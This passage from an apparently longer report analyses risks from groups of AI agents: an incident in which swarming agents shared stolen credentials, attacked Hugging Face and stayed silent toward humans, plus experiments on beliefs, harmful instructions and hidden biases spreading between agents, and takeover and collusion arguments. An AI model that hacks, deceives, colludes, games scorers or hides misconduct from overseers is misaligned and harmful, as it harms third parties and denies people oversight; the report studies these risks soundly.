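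The harmless beliefs spread more easily. A team running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, took up the cause of whales, wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, though it had no access to email. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

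Gemini agents that adopted the belief abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues that had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and agents sent a command to the surrounding cloud system in only one of 20 trials. Beliefs spread much less when the original agent could reach the others only through one colleague.

The other experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. Agents that had adopted the idea then met new agents, for up to ten meetings in a row. The researchers tested both beliefs and instructions, which ranged from creating a text file that promoted a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files.

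Researchers got all four of the actions they describe to spread among agents running on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that had copied the text into the file it loads at the start of every session passed it on in 55% of meetings. An agent that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17%, and when it failed to, this was usually because it never brought the subject up. R is the average number of further agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. For R to exceed 1, an agent of the first kind would have to meet two others, and an agent of the second kind about six.

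Agents tended to change beliefs as they passed them on, usually rewording them into something more acceptable to the next agent. Beliefs survived intact mainly when agents copied them word for word. In one case, a text about American dominance became a note about depending on a particular processor and operating system. In another, a call for AI rights kept only its invitation to treat the next agent as real. These diluted versions spread just as well as the originals.

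Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost immune, even when the researchers tried to develop texts that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the text. Agents with work to do were less susceptible than idle ones, mostly because they got distracted and forgot to pass the idea on. The ideas also failed to spread in a simulated social network for agents, except when the researchers combined them with ordinary malicious software. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no evidence that they had succeeded on a large scale.

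Resistance varied widely between models and did not simply follow capability. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the harmful instructions and warned its partner about them, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed their texts mainly on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the attacks were not tailored to most of the other models. They did try to tailor texts to Sonnet 4.6, but failed even with harmless instructions.

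Newer Claude models also seem better at noticing when another agent is lying. Anthropic had a listener agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the listener wasn't told that any of them might lie. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could catch the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

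These results are only partly reassuring about an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A mind virus has to draw an agent away from its task, and a warning can make the agent suspicious of anything that does this. The message board offered agents help with the task they were stuck on. An agent that would refuse to copy a strange manifesto into its instructions might still accept a useful method from another agent, and nobody has tested whether a warning would change that. Anderson suggests that the results may be weak partly because ideas that would spread in a real group are hard to simulate.

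### Influence that no one can read

People or software can search agents' messages for a manifesto. But *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a bias that passes between agents in messages that never mention it. It built on the finding that telling a language model to love a certain number can shift its preferences on unrelated matters. For example, telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to love 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal.

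The researchers tried all thousand three-digit numbers and chose the ten that most increased the preference for each animal. They then set up a chain of six agents. They told the first agent to love one of these numbers and to spread that love to the second, which talked to the third, and so on. Afterwards they asked each agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded the conversations, under 1% of the total, in which an agent had mentioned the animal.

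On average, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as usual, and the sixth agent about three times as often. Those multiples exaggerate the hidden influence, because conversations about randomly chosen numbers also changed the answers. Compared with those conversations, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent, fivefold for the third and twofold for the sixth. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

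Weckbecker and colleagues also tested for an effect on honesty. They picked numbers that made the model more or less accurate on a test of common misconceptions, and passed them along a chain of three agents. The third agent averaged 73.8% with the numbers chosen to lower accuracy and 74.2% with those chosen to raise it. Talking about numbers at all had a much larger effect, since the model scored 78.7% with ordinary instructions and no conversation. A later conference version of *Thought Virus* replaced "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which describes these results better.

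The finding still matters for control because Anderson expects this kind of influence to be much harder to filter or monitor than open persuasion. The influence depends on the agents being alike. A number linked to lions in one model may have no such link in another. A message that shifts one agent's preferences may therefore not affect an agent running on a different model, but a company that runs two hundred copies of one model doesn't have this protection.

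### Training agents to take orders

Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part in why agents in the Hugging Face incident listened to one another so readily. This training prepares a model to carry out tasks that an orchestrator gives it. The model may generalize further than its developer intended and treat a request from any agent as a legitimate assignment. Wijk and colleagues mention a similar suggestion by one researcher, which they did not investigate.

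The agents' stated reasons only partly fit this explanation. In the investigators' sample, far more agents joined the attack to learn about the scorer than to carry out an assignment or help their peers. Most joined because they thought the attack would help with their own task. Deference may still have contributed, for example by making agents trust the board's judgement that attacking Hugging Face was worth the effort. It would also help explain why some agents gave up their own chances when others pressed them to.

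A direct test would compare versions of the same model with and without subagent training. Researchers would count how often each version complied when another agent's request conflicted with its own task. No such comparison is public. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents running on an Anthropic model also coordinated without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training, but this is unconfirmed.

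There is better evidence that training can cause this general kind of problem. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

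Anderson would worry less if agents learned to band together from subagent training than if they learned it because it helps them succeed at many kinds of task. In the second case, the habit could return whenever developers reward success. He warns that training agents to ignore one another carries its own risk, because agents that resist outside influence may cling to their current goal and become less willing to accept correction from people.

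Deference could also increase the risk of takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. If agents readily abandon their own tasks for a group's, a few agents with a dangerous goal could recruit and direct many that had no such goal. Anderson's most extreme example is a sudden takeover attempt by all the agents working in an AI company's main code repository. That would require the group to have a far more ambitious aim than passing a test.

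### Do swarms become more ambitious?

Anderson argues that unsanctioned swarms will tend to have more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. His reasoning loosely follows a Redwood Research post by Hu and Mallen about indirect takeover risk from swarms. He divides the argument into formation, drift and selection, and acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence.

Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, because such goals take more computing power, skill and access than one agent has. The incident partly supports this, since agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck. But they were stuck because the benchmark contained broken tasks, and they were only trying to pass. Anderson expects the link to ambition to appear later, once agents are so capable that they get stuck only on very ambitious goals. Even then, badly designed tasks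 would presumably still leave agents with modest goals stuck.

Drift would happen inside an existing swarm. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, those with the most ambitious goals would want more influence and try hardest to spread them. Anderson calls this step more speculative, and the incident doesn't support it. Over several days, the swarm stayed focused on its test. Its agents became willing to do more to pass it, going from asking for help to breaking into another company. This escalation is alarming, but it doesn't show that the agents acquired a more ambitious goal.

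The experiments on mind viruses suggest the opposite, if anything. Beliefs became milder as agents passed them on, because agents adopted mild versions more readily. An ambitious agent may try harder to spread its goal, but other agents also have to accept it. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that ideas adapted to spread better over longer chains, but an idea that spreads better need not be more ambitious. Their chains were short, and the swarm lasted only days, so neither rules out drift over months.

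If companies keep shutting swarms down, selection will favour those that are hardest to find and try hardest to continue. Anderson notes that OpenAI erased the agents' early message board without realising what it was, and that agents later set up another.

The new board is weak evidence for selection, which in Anderson's sense requires something to pass from one swarm to the next. The old messages were gone, and similar agents in a similar situation did the same thing again. Something did pass between swarms after 13 July, when later agents found the surviving board and adopted its system for signing messages. They are known to have inherited this method, but there is no sign that they also inherited a larger aim.

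A swarm can also be persistent without being ambitious. The agents at OpenAI, for example, were extremely persistent about a test score. Selection would favour ambition only if ambitious swarms survived shutdowns better than modest ones, but a swarm that tries to gain more power might attract attention sooner.

Drift and selection both take time, so they depend on how long companies let unsanctioned groups last. If a company finds such a group within hours and clears away what it left behind, the group's aims have little chance to change. Misconduct can also spread through training, which is slower but does not require the group to survive. Anderson expects accounts of the Hugging Face incident to end up in future models' training data, and some OpenAI models had already interacted with the swarm while in training. He does not expect one incident to have a large effect, but thinks repeated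 incidents could make each new generation of models more inclined to form swarms.

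## Failures to act, report or share evidence

The fourth premise of the argument for controlling groups is that every agent in an unsanctioned group may fail to report it. These agents are the first to see the group's messages, so a company with two hundred coding assistants might rely on at least one of them to report the group. If none did, any check that relies on their reports would fail, and the group could last longer.

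### Why omissions are hard to detect

An assistant that notices a flaw in the payment system and tells nobody produces the same output as one that noticed nothing. To catch the omission, a reviewer has to know that the assistant saw the flaw and had a way to report it, and that the company expected a report.

A program can detect an agent's failure to act only if someone has specified in advance what the agent should do. At any moment there are countless things an agent is not doing, and nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose the company tells its assistants to report any flaw in the payment system to the security team within an hour. A program can then look for assistants that worked on the faulty file and check whether a report followed.

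The rule can produce many false alarms. If each of two hundred assistants has a 1% chance per day of reporting a flaw that doesn't exist, the security team gets about 60 false reports a month. If a real flaw turns up once a month, only about one report in 60 is genuine, and the team may stop reading the reports carefully.

Some omissions are noticed sooner than others. When an agent fails to act, the result is often visible. At the simulated clinic, for example, agents had all the facts about an urgent patient and booked nothing. When an agent fails to object or to share evidence, the group makes a poor decision that can look like an honest mistake. A failure to report may stay hidden until someone discovers the harm itself.

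### Five reasons for silence

An assistant that keeps quiet about the payment flaw may do so for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | What happens | What should make the assistant report |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | It never sees the flaw, or doesn't recognise it as one | Pointing out the flaw |
| No channel | It would report the flaw but has nowhere to send a report | A reporting tool |
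| Deference | It accepts its colleagues' view that the flaw doesn't matter | Hiding the colleagues' opinions |
| Expecting another to report | It assumes that a colleague has reported the flaw or will | Knowing that no one else has seen it |
| Shared interest | A report would set back its own task or the group's | Removing the cost of reporting |

An agent working alone may fail to report a flaw out of ignorance or because it has no channel for reporting. In a group, it may also stay silent because it defers to other agents or expects one of them to report. That expectation can even make a large group less likely to speak up than a single agent. Suppose an assistant working alone would report a flaw half the time. If two hundred assistants see the flaw and each cuts its chance of reporting to 1/200 of what it would be alone, each reports with a probability of 0.25%. If they act independently,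 the chance that nobody reports is 0.9975²⁰⁰, or about 61%, compared with 50% for the lone assistant. Psychologists call the human version of this problem the bystander effect.

### Warnings and refusals in the Hugging Face incident

Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that warned a human about other agents' hacking or cheating, or considered doing so. It flagged ten cases, some of them wrongly. Between three and six agents had considered a warning, and none tried to send one.

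The agents constantly reported to one another. Between 7 and 13 July, they posted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas. One agent found that a stolen Hugging Face credential had stopped working and posted this on the message board, although it no longer needed anything from the other agents.

According to an AI analysis of the few agents that considered giving a warning, some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report. One that had come across leaked Hugging Face secrets wrote, "We can notify? No user," and decided only to avoid using them. Some told the message board instead, which they regarded as a reasonable authority. One agent found a private key in some logs and asked the board for urgent containment, although another agent had presumably caused the leak.

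Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI had given the agents any way to reach a person, but they note that agents which saw no route did not look for one. Agents could have improvised a route, since they had reached the open internet and were requesting access to restricted datasets, at least one of which required manual approval. One agent had also found email credentials and considered writing to a dataset's owner. Agents were therefore willing to contact people when it might help with their tasks.

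To send a warning by these routes, an agent would have had to use access that nobody had authorised. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and an agent with similar scruples might also have hesitated to email a warning. Those scruples were selective, since the agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face credentials a day before the attack.

The agent that refused to join the attack had inferred that another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues do not report what it did next, but their search found no agent that went on to warn a human. Another agent realised it could shut down or delete some of Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk, but it kept using its stolen credentials. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions that OpenAI's own report also describes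 some well-behaved agents, but an agent can behave well by refusing to do harm and still leave hundreds of others to continue.

### Which reasons fit the transcripts

Agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task, so ignorance of this explains little of their silence. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents may still have misjudged how much people already knew. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so some could have assumed that OpenAI would find out anyway, though the investigators report no agent reasoning this way.

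Deference is a better explanation, because agents asked the board to approve risky steps and took their concerns to it, as an employee would go to a manager. Some agents decided that reporting was not their task. They may have been leaving it to someone else, but none is known to have written that another agent would warn a human.

The agents had an obvious shared motive to stay silent, because a warning would probably have ended the whole project. Yet they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people, though they often reasoned about automated checks. In the clearest exception, an agent considered keeping a method off the board, apparently in part because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw it relied on. If the agents had agreed to hide information from humans, their reasoning should contain more examples like this.

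Fewer than one in 200 of the agents are known to have considered alerting a human, and the rest do not seem to have thought of it. Platformer described the group as having a "near-total aversion" to doing so, but "aversion" suggests that the agents considered a warning and rejected the idea.

The count depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack and may have missed some agents that considered a warning. A supervising AI system's failure to report what it sees is also an omission. In the case where an AI reviewer failed to make an agent's deception clear, the agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues asked a second AI reviewer to check the case, and it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the change had been approved on the message board.

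### What total silence can show

If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board had an independent 1% chance of warning a human, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about 6 in a million. For only the 700 that joined the attack, it would be about 9 in 10,000. The agents' silence is therefore strong evidence against each having had an independent 1% chance of warning a human.

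Total silence would be unremarkable if each agent's chance of reporting were much lower. At 0.1% per agent, all 1,200 would stay silent about 30% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, total silence rules out only chances above about 0.25% per agent. But so many agents, with different tasks and budgets, would be unlikely to have such a low chance for unrelated reasons. The silence therefore points to a common cause, which could have been their training, their instructions, the test environment or the board itself.

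A missing reporting channel would be such a cause, and it involves no collusion. Suppose an investigator initially thought there was a 1% chance that the agents lacked a usable channel, and that with a channel each agent would have had a 1% chance of reporting. If none reports, the investigator should put the probability of a missing channel at about 99.9%.

This calculation considers only two possibilities. An agreement to keep quiet would produce the same silence, as would training that left the agents with no inclination to report, so the cause can't be identified from the silence alone. The agents' reasoning provides some evidence that they lacked a channel for reporting, but very little that they had agreed to keep quiet.

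The few agents that considered a warning add little to this calculation. If each had a 50% chance of following through, all of them would still have stayed silent 2% of the time if there were six, or 13% if there were three. The more striking result is how few agents considered a warning.

Common causes of failure matter because having many potential whistleblowers protects a company only if they do not all fail together. In the earlier example of a harmful software release by a group of 100 assistants, a 5% chance that each unwilling assistant would raise an alarm cut the risk from 7.9% to 0.056%. If there is also a 10% chance that none of the assistants can raise an alarm, the risk rises to about 0.84%, fifteen times as high.

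### Silence when nobody asked for a report

The incident supports the first half of the premise, that even a very large group can stay silent. It is weaker evidence that silence can make checks that rely on a group's members fail, because OpenAI is not known to have had such a check in this test. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions required each agent to use one specified flaw, and an agent would fail if it used any other method. They mention no instruction to report other agents, and no one else has disclosed one.

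Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the test in a sealed environment. They could give some agents a tool for contacting a person, and others the same tool with an instruction to report misconduct. Half of each set would also have access to a message board. If agents began to report as soon as they had the tool, the likely explanation would be that they had previously lacked a way to do so. If they reported when working alone but not when they had the board, something about the group must have kept them quiet. Researchers could run the experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still available.

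An agent found working Hugging Face credentials about 19 hours before agents first extracted files from a Hugging Face server, so a prompt report might have prevented the attack if someone had acted on it. But OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and accepted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro.

Agents sometimes ask for a human without being told to, as many did when they ended their fights in Anthropic's translation experiment. Those agents were stuck in conflicts that a human could resolve, whereas a human who learned of the July attack would probably have stopped all the agents. This difference fits the explanation that agents keep quiet because they share an interest. However, the two cases also involved different models and kinds of task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

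### Groups that fail to pool what they know

Agents can withhold evidence even when no one gains by it. Suppose four assistants must choose between two payment libraries, A and B. All four know the same three facts in favour of A and one in favour of B. Each also knows one fact in favour of B that the others don't know. Each assistant therefore knows three facts for A and two for B, but together they know five for B. If only one of them mentions its extra fact, that assistant still prefers A and the other three see a tie.

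Anthropic gave groups of four agents what psychologists call hidden-profile tasks. The agents discussed two options and then voted on decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The facts that the agents had in common favoured the worse option, but facts that individual agents held alone should have decided the vote for the better one. The researchers ran 400 episodes with each model.

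In groups running on Mythos 5, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the agents could weigh the evidence once they had it.

If the four agents had each tossed a coin, the better option would have won at least three votes in about 31% of episodes. Groups running on the other models therefore did slightly better than chance at best, and some did worse. A group can do worse than chance because Anthropic designed the tasks so that the facts all the agents know favor the worse option. This means the scores do not measure how often groups make bad decisions in ordinary work.

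A group can fail to use an agent's private fact in two ways. The agent may not realise that the fact matters and so never mention it, or it may mention the fact but let it drop when the others prefer to stick with the apparent consensus. Anthropic notes that groups of people fail in both ways, but the voting results do not show which was more common among the agents. Researchers could find out by counting how many private facts came up in each discussion.

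Making agents more willing to trust a lone voice would help at the second point, but it could make them easier to deceive. Anthropic warns that simply raising or lowering an agent's trust would fix one problem and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best on the hidden-profile tasks and also resisted a lying scout better than the Sonnet models. Better judgement about whom to believe may help with both problems, although even Mythos 5 groups failed in about 15% of episodes.

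These agents had the same goal, a way to talk to one another and no reason to hide anything. If the agents in July stayed quiet because they had no channel for reporting, a reporting tool might have been enough. Such a tool would not help an assistant that has seen the decisive clue to a flaw in the payment system but does not realise that anyone else needs to know.

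## Is a group of agents one agent or many?

One explanation for why some 1,200 agents all kept quiet is that they were really one agent. If copies of one model share an aim, they may amount to a single misaligned agent that can do more at once. The company with two hundred coding assistants would then have the same control problem it had with one assistant, on a larger scale, and the argument for treating groups separately would fail.

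In *Ajeya Cotra*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with one of the METR investigators, host Dwarkesh Patel says of the July agents that "it's like one guy, really", because they mostly ran on the same model with similar instructions. He argues that people act as a check on one another because they grow up separately, but if one copy of a model decides to join a conspiracy, the others probably will too.

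If Patel is right, control becomes simpler in one respect, because retraining the model changes all two hundred assistants and testing one reveals a good deal about the rest. Cotra agrees up to a point. She says that if 1,200 copies of Patel sat in separate rooms, watching one would give strong evidence of what the others would do. But copies can be predictable without being united. Nothing one copy learned would reach the others, and each room would need its own guard.

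Copies of a model also behave differently when their circumstances differ, so shared weights are not enough to make a group of agents one agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and most never found the message board. In Anthropic's translation experiment, three instances of the same model sabotaged one another because their jobs conflicted.

### Four tests of unity

For the purposes of control, four questions help to decide whether a group is one agent:

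- **Shared aim:** do the members pursue the same outcome, even when it costs them their own task?
- **Shared memory:** does what one member learns become available to the rest?
- **Replaceable members:** if someone removes a member, can another carry on its work?
- **Single point of correction:** is there one place where a new instruction or a shutdown changes what the whole group does?

The table applies these tests to three groups and to one agent that leaves notes for its later runs.

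| | Shared aim | Shared memory | Replaceable members | Single point of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with subagents | Mostly | Through the orchestrator | Subagents only | Mostly, at the orchestrator |
| Hugging Face swarm | Partly | Largely, on the message board | Largely | None within the group |
| Pricing agents of rival firms | No | Public prices only | No | None |
| One agent with notes | Yes, if its instructions stay the same | Whatever it wrote down | Each run replaces the last | Its instructions and notes |

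An orchestrator with subagents comes closest to being a single agent. Kilo, a company that makes coding agents, describes the usual arrangement as a parent agent whose subagents work in isolation and report back when they finish. The orchestrator therefore collects what the group knows, and correcting it eventually corrects the group, though subagents may first finish what they are doing. Agents that divide the work can still end up pursuing different aims, as happened in the news-recommender team.

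The pricing agents of rival firms are the furthest from being one agent. Each serves its own firm and would take customers from the others, and no firm can correct a competitor's agent. Together they can still keep prices high at their customers' expense, so a group can do harm as a group without being anything like a single agent.

The agent with notes is the reverse case, because most people would count it as one agent. Yet each run is a new instance whose only information about earlier runs comes from the notes they left. If the company stops a misbehaving run but leaves the notes in place, the next run may continue the misconduct. Misconduct can therefore survive a shutdown even without a group, as long as the memory is stored outside what the company switches off.

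### How united the Hugging Face swarm was

The agents on the message board called themselves a collective, and some gave up their own chances to help it. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the group's research would have made much less progress without those sacrifices. She said agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others, but not for a small one. If the group had had a single aim, its members would have had no individual losses to weigh against the benefit to the others.

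The agents' rules for working together also suggest that the group is many agents rather than one. The agents marked who owned a shared resource, vetoed one another's plans and eventually signed their messages, none of which a single mind would need to do. At first the investigators could not tell whether the talk of holds and vetoes had any effect or was just what Cotra calls "weird play-acting". After tracing individual projects from start to finish, they concluded that the rules worked and that agents mostly obeyed them, though Wijk and colleagues report that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

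The board's founder and the organiser PHASEONE[big] had the same task, so comparing them is a small natural experiment. The founder called the newcomer an "exact duplicate" and handed over its notes, much as an agent leaves notes for its next run. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the founder prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials, and that search never became a major priority for PHASEONE[big]. The two had different budgets and had seen different things, which was apparently enough for them to choose different projects.

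The group's work continued as members came and went. Cotra says most of the agents in the attack seem to have been recent arrivals, and new organisers had taken over by then. But activity fell sharply after a large fraction of the agents stopped on 12 July, and some remaining agents that lost access to other systems decided to wait for it to return. The most important organisers and many ordinary members stopped at the same time, so nobody can tell which loss mattered more.

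The best evidence that the group was one agent comes from a week later, on 19 July, when agents running on a different model found the old messages and completed a project that the earlier agents had left unfinished, according to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report. The aim and the knowledge had passed to agents with different weights. If something held the group together over that week, it was the message board more than the model, and retraining the first model would not have removed the board.

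No agent on the message board could have stopped the whole group. The single point of control was outside the group, with OpenAI, which could stop the agents because they all ran on its computers. Even so, when OpenAI erased the first message board in early July, the correction did not last, because new agents soon built another.

### Bees, prisoners and the route to takeover

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who founded a nonprofit that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm to a colony of bees. He says that bees all work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Bees can divide up tasks without orders from the queen, so the comparison fits a group whose organisers appointed themselves.

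The comparison works less well for the agents' aims. Worker bees mostly depend on the queen to pass on their genes, so they gain little by competing with the hive. Patel makes a similar point about ants, quoting the biologist E. O. Wilson's verdict on communism: "Great idea, wrong species." AI developers, by contrast, can reward agents for the group's success or for their own. Cotra notes that developers have long trained game-playing systems against one another. In the July test, each agent had its own task to pass, and many joined in because the group might help them pass it.

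Krueger's other comparison in the same article fits that better. He asks readers to imagine prison inmates whose handcuffs have come off, so that they can cooperate and contact allies outside. Prisoners are separate people with similar reasons to escape. A guard would plan differently for a prison than for a hive, because a prisoner, unlike a bee, might inform on the others in exchange for a shorter sentence.

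Some advocates of research on multi-agent safety think the debate has focused too much on single minds. They complain that OpenAI neglected known dangers of groups even after seeing agents communicate, and that safety researchers then discussed the attack mainly as a step towards takeover by one model. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) had already observed that studies of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, typically pictured it as the mind of one rational agent. The advocates argue that developers who think about one model put off measures such as testing whole groups, watching for collusion and giving agents a way to report it.

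OpenAI's conduct before the attack supports the complaint. Its incident leaders had not understood why communication between agents mattered, although Hammond and colleagues had described the risks of collusion more than a year earlier. But even if the complaint is right, the attack may still have been an important step towards takeover, and Cotra's account of that danger is about a group of agents.

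Cotra worries about what she calls a rogue deployment, a set of running agents that no person started or knows about. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, she describes how one inside an AI company could grow. It would recruit each new model the company trained, or tamper with the training so that the model served the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its research to AI systems, and governments and armed forces would come to rely on those systems too. Cotra thinks that within six months agents will quite likely be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment, unless companies' security improves dramatically.

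She sees July as a step in that direction for several reasons. A year earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent looking for a shortcut that took minutes, whereas these agents worked for days on projects that might have needed weeks. They also gathered access and tools in case they became useful later, often without a particular plan for them. And they helped one another in ways that left the helper worse off.

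Cotra acknowledges that the agents hardly thought about people, and that those on 19 July made so much noise that OpenAI soon shut them down, but she suspects this was luck. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check them, so they planned around it. If they had read about human reviewers, they might have planned around humans just as energetically. That is plausible, since the same models can discuss human behaviour in great detail, but nobody has tested it. Her path to takeover also requires a group to keep expanding after its original task is gone, and the July agents never stopped thinking about theirs.

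In Cotra's scenario, the danger persists even as all the members, and the models they run on, change. A developer could miss this danger by looking only for a single dangerous model, or by expecting separate agents to interfere with one another.

### The case for many separate systems

Eric Drexler takes almost the opposite view, that many separate AI systems can be safer than one. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), which adapts a section of the 2019 report, he argues that people can use superintelligent systems without trusting any of them. He would divide a large undertaking among systems with separate roles:

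- Several systems compete to propose plans and criticise one another's proposals.
- People choose a plan, with advice from other systems that compete to find problems.
- Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, within a budget and a schedule.
- Further systems monitor the work and report to people.

Neither this arrangement nor any of its parts is a superintelligent agent. Drexler assumes that the parts might try to collude, and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish systems. He gives six conditions that hinder it. The table compares these with the conditions among the company's coding assistants and the agents on the July message board.

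| Condition that hinders collusion | Two hundred coding assistants | Agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion has to include many agents | Depends on the harm | Apparently not |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Only where several must approve | No |
| Agents differ in history and objectives | Hardly, with one model and similar instructions | Somewhat, in task and budget |
| Agents can communicate only through narrow channels | No, they share a repository | Intended, but not achieved |
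| Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others | No | No, some ran for days |
| Agents lack common knowledge of their situation | No | No, they pooled it |

Neither group meets most of the conditions, so the July attack does not refute Drexler. He was writing mainly about systems that answer questions and whose designers control what information reaches them, and OpenAI's test was not that kind of system. The attack does count against the looser hope that a large enough group will always contain someone who reports the others. Patel admits that he held this hope and expected any conspiracy of AI agents to collapse as soon as one member informed on the rest.

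Having many agents doesn't prevent harm if a few are enough to cause it, as in the earlier example of a harmful release that takes three willing assistants. More agents help when all of them must approve an action. Suppose the company releases software only if three reviewing agents all approve, and each overlooks a harmful change 10% of the time. If they err independently, all three overlook it 0.1% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three overlook it 10% of the time, and the company has in effect one reviewer. A shared weakness removes much of the benefit even if the reviewers are otherwise independent. If there is a further 5% chance that it makes all three miss the change, the risk is about 5.1%.

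Much of Drexler's case therefore depends on diversity, which companies will find hard to achieve. Patel suggests models from outside the leading companies, including ones anyone can download, might be more willing to expose a conspiracy. Cotra doubts they could keep the leading models in check, because they will be so much less capable. She sees more promise in using such a model as a trusted inspector between rivals, for example under an agreement between the United States and China. Even the outside investigators of the July attack relied on a model that had taken part in it.

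Different objectives alone are not enough to prevent collusion either. Rival sellers have opposed interests and separate owners, so they should count as diverse in Drexler's sense, but they also meet repeatedly and can see one another's prices. Drexler lists repeated, observable decisions among the conditions that make collusion easier. A designer who meets one of his conditions for preventing collusion but neglects another may gain very little.

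Separate roles do seem to have some effect, even on copies, since conflicting jobs were enough to make the agents in the translation experiment rivals. With Mythos 5, however, the rivalry nearly always ended in a truce, and Drexler would presumably want critics who don't stop disagreeing so easily.

Drexler expects developers to want his conditions for ordinary commercial reasons. Competing proposals improve quality, varied critics catch more errors, and limited communication keeps one component's faults from affecting another. Fixed models that start fresh on each problem also give stable results. Developers have done some of this. Anthropic, for example, had a separate agent judge whether reported vulnerabilities were real.

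Other commercial incentives favor open communication between agents. Kilo reports that in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, agents that shared their findings in a group chat solved hard problems better and at a lower total cost. They stopped duplicating one another's work and quit once one of them had the answer. Kilo sells tools of this kind, so this is not independent evidence, but the reason it gives is obvious. Open communication makes agents more useful, but Drexler also lists it among the conditions that make collusion easier.

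Drexler's conditions also face the familiar objection that they would not hold back truly superintelligent systems. On this view, if all the systems could gain by cooperating, they would find a way that their designers had not foreseen, perhaps by predicting one another's choices without messages. Drexler considers the claim that collusion is inevitable ill-founded, because systems with different knowledge and adversarial roles would have good reason to expect betrayal. Nobody can test either claim on superintelligent systems. The experiments with current models show that agents can match one another's behaviour without messages, but that doing so can hurt them, as when identical players of the prisoner's dilemma all defected.

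### What stays the same under either description

Suppose the two hundred assistants have begun to disable a safety test, and two engineers disagree about whether they are dealing with one agent or two hundred. Whoever is right, they have to find every running copy and any notes that would lead a later run to do the same thing, and they have to piece together what happened from two hundred contexts. If a single assistant had disabled the test through two hundred open terminals, they could have read what happened in one log and stopped it with one shutdown. The unity objection, that only the size of the problem has changed, doesn't account for this difference.

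The engineers should also agree about reviews and tests. If the copies are one agent, a review by another copy is that agent checking its own work, and if they are many, the reviewer is a colleague likely to share the same blind spot. Either way, the company needs a different kind of reviewer. Testing one assistant in isolation leaves out the repository and the other assistants, which affect what it does whether the assistants are one agent or many.

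The two engineers would try different fixes. The one who thinks the assistants are one agent would retrain the model and expect every copy to change. The other would change what the assistants can see of one another's work, or give some of them opposing roles. Running a few assistants on isolated copies of the repository would help show which fix is more likely to work.

Both engineers can at least shut down all the assistants, because their company runs them. When pricing agents belong to rival firms, no single company can shut them all down, whether we call the group one agent or many.

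## Controls on agents run by one organisation

The company that runs two hundred coding assistants can read their logs, change their instructions, cut their connections and shut them all down. Groups of agents should be easiest to control in this setting, so it is a fair test of the fifth premise, that safeguards that address one agent at a time miss harms that arise between agents.

### How far one organisation's control reaches

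Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose controls on all of them. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under shared rules. In open environments, agents interact under no common authority. The tier depends on where a company chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are.

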